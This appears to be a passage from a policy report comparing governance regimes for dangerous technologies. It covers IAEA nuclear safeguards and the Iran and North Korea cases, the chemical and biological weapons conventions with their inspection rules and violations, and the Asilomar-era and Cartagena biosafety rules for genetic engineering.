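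Some critics think the agency's thresholds are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of what they are now. The agency would then assume that a bomb needs only about 1 kilogram of plutonium, and the uncertainty in the example would be enough for eighty bombs. The center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that states should forbid large plutonium and enrichment plants unless inspectors can credibly promise to detect any significant diversion. This would be a narrow ban within a safety regime, close to what the consultants wanted in 1946.

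Fuel for ordinary power stations can make it easier to build a bomb. A 2004 study for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center found that a state that seized fresh reactor fuel and enriched it further would need only a fifth of the effort required to start from natural uranium.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed that inspectors could miss undeclared nuclear work, a bigger gap than measurement error. It was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years. Iraq had used an enrichment method that few people had thought to look for because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War.

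The agency could check whether states' declarations were correct but had little power to find out whether they were complete. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol to fill this gap. States that accept it must also report uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

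The protocol is voluntary. By about 2020 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. The rules are also much looser for countries that already have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states the agency could vouch only for material in selected facilities, and that their agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the agency checks only particular items and sites.

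### How many states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built a weapon.

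This is a much better record than the consultants expected from national ownership and inspection, though safeguards are not the only reason. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could afford them rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work largely under American pressure. Kennedy's figure was also a warning, so comparing it with the present total gives only a rough measure of success.

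In North Korea, detection worked but enforcement failed. Inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the treaty. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Baruch had warned of this kind of delay and blamed the veto, but no Security Council vote could have removed North Korea's ability to retaliate against its neighbours.

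### Iran

States have resorted to force over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran hid enrichment work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. A 2015 agreement with six major powers limited its enrichment and opened it to unusually close inspection, but the United States pulled out in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

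Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running and ended inspections there. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and that its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

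Nobody outside Iran can now account for its highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the eve of the bombing. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

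The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

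Bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of the material it most needed to monitor. The precedent is unpromising, because after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded the secret nuclear programme that inspectors found ten years later. Other governments may also notice that inspections did not protect Iran's declared sites, although Iran's earlier concealment helped create the suspicion that led to the attacks.

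IAEA chief Grossi told the agency's general conference in September that he remains "stubbornly optimistic" about restoring checks in Iran. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) also reports that he contrasts Iran with Syria, where the agency has been verifying compliance after years of concern.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review it. In 2026 they met for four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over one sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier condemnation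 of the attacks on its facilities.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes more narrowly that these conferences should stop focusing on regional quarrels. Viet said that Iran was a very important reason for the deadlock but not the only one.

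The failure did not change any state's legal duties, and the safeguards agreements remain in force, but it showed how hard the regime is to update. The Additional Protocol was possible because the agency's board could approve a model text and let each state decide whether to accept it. Review conferences, however, work by consensus, so a few governments can block a statement that nearly all the others would accept.

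### The 2017 prohibition treaty

By 2017, many countries without nuclear weapons had lost patience. They had kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by not acquiring such weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers still had thousands of warheads and no timetable for giving them up. That year, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory.

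No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), so it covers none of the world's warheads. For most members, it repeats a promise they had already made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, reports that 101 states support the treaty and that its first review conference produced nine decisions. That conference was more successful at reaching agreement than the NPT's meeting, but agreement is easier when no nuclear-armed state takes part.

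The treaty also leaves much of the verification to be worked out later. Members must keep their existing safeguards. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to destroy its weapons under the supervision of an international authority, which the parties have not yet chosen. Baruch said in 1946 that nobody would have faith in a treaty "merely outlawing" the bomb, and the nuclear powers make a similar complaint today.

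The treaty's defenders reply that it works by stigmatizing nuclear weapons, as earlier bans stigmatized chemical weapons and landmines, and that the stigma also affects countries that never signed. The United States, for example, largely followed the landmine treaty's rules for years without joining it. In the nuclear case, allied governments may find it harder to host nuclear weapons, banks and pension funds may refuse to invest in firms that make them, and voters may ask why their country relies on something that so many others have outlawed.

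The comparison with landmines has limits, because generals could replace landmines with other weapons, while nuclear-armed governments believe their survival depends on the bomb. Stigma also puts more pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise, than on Russia, China or North Korea. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests some kind of taboo, but it existed for decades before the treaty. The nuclear-armed states have so far continued to modernise their arsenals. The treaty's defenders could fairly answer that five years is a short time to judge a change in moral attitudes.

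### What each side takes from the nuclear case

Supporters of safety regimes can point out that the sweeping Baruch Plan was never adopted, while a more modest bargain brought inspectors into most of the world. A complete ban on nuclear energy could not have offered reactors in return for inspections. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" draw on this record, though critics dispute the analogy.

Supporters of prohibition can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already bans nuclear weapons for more than 180 countries. Inspectors would have little to enforce if those countries were free to build bombs. The most serious problems have also come from activities that the treaty permits. North Korea separated plutonium and Iran enriched uranium, and each came within reach of a weapon. A stricter treaty that banned national enrichment and plutonium plants would have made those programmes suspicious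 from the first day, as the consultants intended.

Both arguments depend on the properties of uranium. It is the only natural material that can start a chain reaction, and turning it into a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can find and measure, or that an air force can destroy. The consultants wrote that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protecting the world from its misuse would be "vastly more difficult".

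## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors and one without

The materials for chemical and biological weapons are much closer than those for nuclear weapons to the clay and iron that the 1946 consultants had in mind. Factories around the world make poisonous chemicals for plastics and pesticides, and the bacteria that cause anthrax live in soil. Governments have still banned both kinds of weapon outright, while keeping the underlying chemistry and biology legal.

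The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and came into force in 1997. The chemical treaty created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff. The biological treaty has a small support office and no inspectors. Comparing the two treaties gives some idea of what inspection adds to a ban, although the weapons also differ in important ways.

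### A ban on purposes

Under both treaties, the same substance is legal or illegal depending on what its owner wants it for, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. According to the treaty text reproduced in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, parties to the biological treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. They also give up any weapon or equipment designed to deliver such agents.

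The chemical treaty has the same effect, but it starts by treating every toxic chemical as a weapon. It then exempts chemicals that their owner intends for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the text on the OPCW website. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, policing and protection against chemical weapons.

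Quantity matters because inspectors can measure it, whereas they can only infer intentions. Clinics need only minute amounts of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, so an army with several kilograms could not plausibly claim that it was for medical use.

A ban on purposes also doesn't need a complete list of poisons. It covers newly invented nerve agents as well as chlorine, which is legal for treating water but not for use as a weapon. It works less well for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. The biological treaty sets no limits on quantity, and it forbids countries to "develop" weapons but doesn't mention research. A government can therefore study a dangerous germ to make a vaccine, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether that is the real reason.

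### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

A party that suspects another of cheating on the biological treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections during the negotiations. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections partly because it had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. American officials doubted the weapons' military value, since germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

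The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Biopreparat, the organisation Reynolds and Kopel described, did much of the work while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of breaking the treaty but could not force an inspection. The truth began to come out in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of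 the laboratory on a single day, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 and found equipment for testing germs as aerosols and signs of work on smallpox. In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories, so nobody outside the country can be sure how much of the programme ended.

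### The verification protocol and its rejection

These revelations and the discovery of an Iraqi germ programme led the treaty's parties to negotiate a verification protocol. Talks began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have briefly visited randomly selected declared sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected violations at a party's request.

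The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no rewording would fix it. American officials gave three main reasons:

- The visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory could pass as a legitimate one, and a clean report might create false confidence.
- Inspectors could learn secrets from American biodefence laboratories and drug companies.
- The protocol might weaken the controls that countries place on exports of sensitive biological equipment.

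The talks needed consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although the United States remained a party to the convention.

The first two reasons describe the same visits as too weak and too intrusive, but both can be true if honest laboratories show inspectors everything while dishonest ones hide what matters. American officials had some evidence that visits would be too weak. In a secret test, a Pentagon team had used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small germ plant in Nevada for about $1.6 million and made a harmless relative of anthrax. The press revealed the project in September 2001. The test suggested that a small plant would be hard to find, but it also gave critics grounds to suspect that the United States did not want inspectors asking about its own work.

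The second reason is weaker, because chemical companies had faced the same problem and solved much of it. American chemical manufacturers had helped design the chemical treaty's inspections, and negotiators had tested them at real plants. Drug companies were much more hostile to inspections, partly because a single stolen microbial strain could be worth a fortune.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

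The treaty's support office opened in 2006. It reported a staff of three in 2009 (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2009). The 2022 review conference added one post, making four for a treaty with 189 parties (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*).

The same conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and put verification back on the agenda after two decades. The group can also recommend two new bodies, one to review advances in science and another to help countries with peaceful uses of biology. One proposal would model the science body on the chemical treaty's advisory board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The group's sixth session, in August 2025, ended with only a procedural report. The chairman then submitted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for adoption in December, but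 the members could not agree on it, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

Delegates met for two more sessions in 2026 and by late August had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a trade dispute in which some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

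Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group began its final scheduled week on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in a message that day that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. Even an agreement that week would not create inspectors, because the passages on verification mostly list possible topics for later discussions.

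### How chemical inspections work

A country that joins the chemical treaty has 30 days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them, as NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains. It must then destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. A separate system for civilian industry sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose", according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The other two cover chemicals with wider commercial uses.

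| Category | Example | Yearly amount at which a plant must declare | Yearly amount at which inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | More than 100 grams for medicine or research | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
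| Most other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

A few Schedule 2 poisons have lower limits, and so do some unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Phosgene shows how the system treats an ordinary industrial chemical. It killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make hard plastics and foam. A company that makes 25 tonnes a year does not have to declare its plant. If output rises to 150 tonnes, the company must report to its government, which tells the OPCW where the plant is, what the phosgene is for and what range its output falls in, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. Giving a range instead of an exact figure protects commercial secrets.

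At 500 tonnes the plant becomes open to routine inspection. The OPCW chooses among such sites partly at random and gives at least five days' notice. Inspectors have up to 24 hours to compare the plant with its declaration and to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They can visit the same site no more than twice a year. Each country's yearly limit for inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals is three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 declared sites would receive no more than eight visits a year.

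These thresholds determine which factories must be declared, but they don't change which uses of phosgene are legal. A single shell filled with it is a chemical weapon, even if the factory that supplied the phosgene was too small to require declaration.

Routine inspections cover a small part of the chemical industry each year. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industrial inspection in 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), an average of about 165 a year since 1997. Governments had declared about 5,400 sites. At that rate, inspectors would have needed more than thirty years to visit every site once, though they go to the riskiest plants more often and some sites fall below the inspection threshold.

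The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors give 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, which can then take up to 108 more hours to let them into the site. The country may also cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show that it is not hiding a violation.

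No country demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused could retaliate with a demand of its own. Five days may also be long enough to clean a small laboratory, though it is probably too short to hide a large stockpile.

### The destruction of declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, the Indian body that carries out the treaty. Russia and the United States held most of it, and both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying it. Russia finished in 2017. American workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Chemistry World reported that the OPCW had confirmed that the world's declared stockpiles were gone.

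The destruction of declared chemical weapons is one of the largest achievements in the history of disarmament, and because inspectors were present, other governments don't have to take it on trust. However, the OPCW could verify the destruction only of weapons that governments had admitted to owning. The biological treaty also required its parties to destroy their weapons, but nobody counted the weapons or watched their destruction.

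### Syria

Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Russia and the United States pressed it to join, and joining averted American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria declared 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). Foreign ships took away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and specialists destroyed most of them aboard an American vessel, the Cape Ray, according to Business Recorder.

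President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some of its weapons. Its forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018, and the United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). From 2014 onwards, the OPCW would not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete because it had found so many gaps.

In 2017 Russia protected Syria in the Security Council by vetoing an extension of the joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had blamed Syria for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. The chemical treaty's members can decide by a two-thirds vote, so Russia could not veto their decisions. In 2018 they gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and its investigators have since attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, according to the rights group SNHR. In 2021 the members suspended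 Syria's voting rights. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists the remaining penalties as recommendations for collective measures and, in grave cases, referral to the UN.

None of this made Assad give up the weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Syria had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

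The treaty's members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), and a first missile was destroyed in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate. Israeli airstrikes had hit some of the old weapons sites, which made the remains harder to trace.

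### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after exposure to the same poison in a discarded perfume bottle. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identification but did not say who had made the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement, and more than twenty countries joined Britain in expelling over 150 Russian diplomats.

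The OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile less than six months earlier. Novichoks were not yet on any schedule, but using one as a poison was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. In 2019 the treaty's members, including Russia, added them to Schedule 1, the first expansion of the lists. The following year the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok-type agent in his samples. The OPCW confirmed the finding, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials. Russia again denied responsibility.

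An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which is unlikely to be found by monitoring that tracks tonnes of chemicals at factories. Challenge inspections might have a better chance, but no government demanded one in either case. The laboratories' findings did make it much harder to claim that the victims had simply fallen ill.

### How much the inspectors explain

How often states have used chemical and biological weapons is weak evidence of whether inspection works, because the two differ in military value. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the chemical treaty, which has inspectors, while no state is confirmed to have used biological weapons in war since 1975. CBW Events credits the biological treaty, which has no inspectors, with a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. But generals had never found much use for biological weapons, whereas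 poison gas acts within minutes and can drive people out of shelters, which gave Assad a reason to use it against rebel towns.

Military value also helps explain why only one treaty has inspectors. The United States had already judged biological weapons nearly useless, so it could accept a ban without inspections. Chemical weapons mattered more to armies, and the superpowers owned tens of thousands of tonnes of them, so neither wanted to disarm without seeing the other do it. By the 1990s, good protective suits and the end of the Cold War had made gas less useful to both, so they already had reasons to give it up, and inspections made it possible for them to do so.

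Chemical weapons production is easier to inspect because it requires large plants. An army needs tonnes of agent to gas a battlefield, and making that much takes tanks, pipes and deliveries that inspectors can check against a company's books. Accounting works badly for microbes, because a government could destroy its entire declared stock and grow a new one from a single hidden vial. The equipment for growing microbes as weapons also looks much like the equipment for making vaccines or beer.

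But some biological programmes are large enough to leave visible signs. The Soviet one had whole research towns and enormous fermenters, and what British and American visitors saw in a few days at four sites alarmed them. In 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq established that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq then admitted to producing germs for weapons. The inspectors had exceptional powers because Iraq had lost a war, but their clue was a trade record, which a peacetime inspectorate could also request. The protocol that the United States rejected would probably have missed a small hidden laboratory, but it would have had a fair chance of exposing another programme on the scale of Biopreparat, or at least of making one harder to hide.

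Inspections did not make Syria tell the truth. Its missing weapons were found after twelve years, and Russia admitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk after thirteen. Both came to light only after the lying government had fallen. But Syria had far fewer weapons to use in the meantime, because inspectors had overseen the removal of 1,300 tonnes. Its neighbours also had an official warning that its declaration was unreliable, whereas the Soviet Union's accusers had only their own intelligence. Majority voting helped too, because a consensus rule like the biological treaty's would have let Russia or Syria itself block the suspension.

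### Whether a dual-use technology can be completely banned

Hughes argued that governments had never agreed to completely prohibit a technology with valuable peaceful uses. That is correct if the technology is chemistry or biology as a whole, which nobody has seriously tried to ban. Even the most dangerous materials have exemptions. A country can keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and the United States and Russia still hold samples of smallpox decades after the disease was eradicated.

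Complete bans on chemical and biological weapons are feasible. Almost every state has accepted them, and the chemical ban led the two largest holders of chemical weapons to destroy everything they had declared. Violations do not make such a ban infeasible, any more than murders make a law against murder infeasible. But a violation matters more when it could kill millions, which is possible with an engineered germ and much less likely with a drum of chlorine.

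A ban on purposes is also limited because it applies only to people who intend harm, and better inspectors could not change that. Joy feared careless laboratories too, but a scientist who accidentally releases a dangerous germ during legitimate vaccine research has not broken either convention.

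## Genetic engineering: from a research pause to biosafety rules

The biologists who first learned to join DNA from different species worried mainly about accidents in legitimate research. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a simpler technique had made such work possible in many more laboratories.

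### The pause of 1974

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

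Nobody could enforce this moratorium, yet as far as anyone knows the world's university laboratories observed it. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because few laboratories could do the experiments, governments paid for most of the work, and companies did not yet have products to lose. The letter also proposed an international meeting to decide what should come next, so scientists could expect the pause to be short.

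The appeal did not restrain secret weapons work. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at about this time, and its scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, one of the things Berg's group had asked colleagues not to do.

### Asilomar and graded containment

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the technique would "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology". They agreed to end the general pause and to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. They also agreed that a few experiments should still not be done, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs.

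The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary benches and careful technique |
| P2 | Restricted access and equipment for sterilising waste |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure that draws air into the laboratory |
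| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste |

Biological containment relied on organisms that would die if they escaped the laboratory. It had three levels. The lowest, EK1, allowed K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly in the gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built one that needed nutrients rarely found in the gut and died in bile. EK3 required a strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals or people.

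Scientists could trade one kind of barrier for the other. To copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria, for instance, they could use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

Two barriers are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory lets one cell in a million escape, and one escaped cell in 100 million survives. A litre of culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so the expected number of survivors is:

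*10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01*

A thousand litres would produce ten survivors, which is one reason the guidelines restricted large batches. This calculation is wrong if a single mistake defeats both barriers, for example if someone grows the wrong strain and then spills it.

### How the rules were relaxed

The precautions soon looked excessive. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then tried one of the feared experiments. They put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and found almost no infections.

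NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until many experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, proposed making the rules voluntary. NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded but relaxed them again.

Because research continued under the rules, patients did not have to wait for new treatments until scientists had settled every question about risk. Bacteria produced human insulin in 1978, and drug companies were selling it by the end of 1982. This is a strong argument for regulation over Joy's relinquishment. However, the good safety record is weak evidence that containment prevented a disaster, because the original fears may have been mistaken, in which case almost any rules would have worked.

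### Who set the rules

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the 1974 letter called for a meeting of "involved scientists". Critics object that this let the people who wanted to do the experiments decide which risks to discuss. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but laboratory workers' unions and the general public had almost no say.

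The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and both later became the subject of separate bans. The narrow agenda helped the scientists reach agreement in four days. But the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later without inspectors, and the biologists who knew most about the new technique had offered no advice on how to verify compliance. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed for regulation, but says its broader implications are still disputed.

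Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more democratic method. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended allowing the work under conditions slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council made those conditions law in 1977. This suggests that ordinary citizens can judge the risks of technical research without resorting to a ban.

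The Asilomar conference did not produce a treaty. The NIH guidelines applied to institutions that received NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Britain wrote its own rules and put trade unionists on the committee that advised on them. Japan and most of Western Europe adopted similar systems. Governments copied one another because their scientists worked together and faced the same hazards, but no country had an international obligation to adopt rules.

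### The Cartagena Protocol

Containment rules don't help much with a crop, because farmers plant it outdoors. By the late 1990s farmers in the Americas were growing modified maize, soya and cotton on a large scale, and many importing countries had no law covering them. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, gives importing countries the right to decide whether to accept certain living modified organisms before they arrive. It covers seeds and live fish, for example, but not flour or cooking oil.

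The Cartagena Protocol's main procedure, "advance informed agreement", applies when someone first sends a modified organism to a country for release into the environment. For example, if a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed in another member country that has never approved it, the company must notify that country's government and describe the maize, the inserted gene and the intended use. If the notice arrives on 1 March, the government has until 30 May (90 days) to acknowledge it and until 26 November (270 days) to decide, but missing either deadline does not count as consent.

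The government then needs a risk assessment, which it can require the company to carry out and pay for. The assessors ask what is new about the plant and how likely and serious each possible harm is. They might study whether its pollen could reach wild relatives, or whether the insecticide it produces would kill harmless insects. The government can approve the seed, refuse it, attach conditions such as a buffer zone, or ask for more information, which pauses the deadline for its decision. Unless it approves without conditions, it must give reasons.

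If the government agrees, the seed travels with papers that identify it as modified. Later shipments of the same seed for the same use can skip the procedure, but the government may change its decision if new evidence appears.

A lighter procedure would apply if the company shipped the same maize for use as animal feed. Brazil would report its own approval to a shared database within 15 days, and importing countries would decide under their own laws. Most modified maize and soya traded internationally is shipped as food or feed, so the strictest procedure applies to only a small part of the trade.

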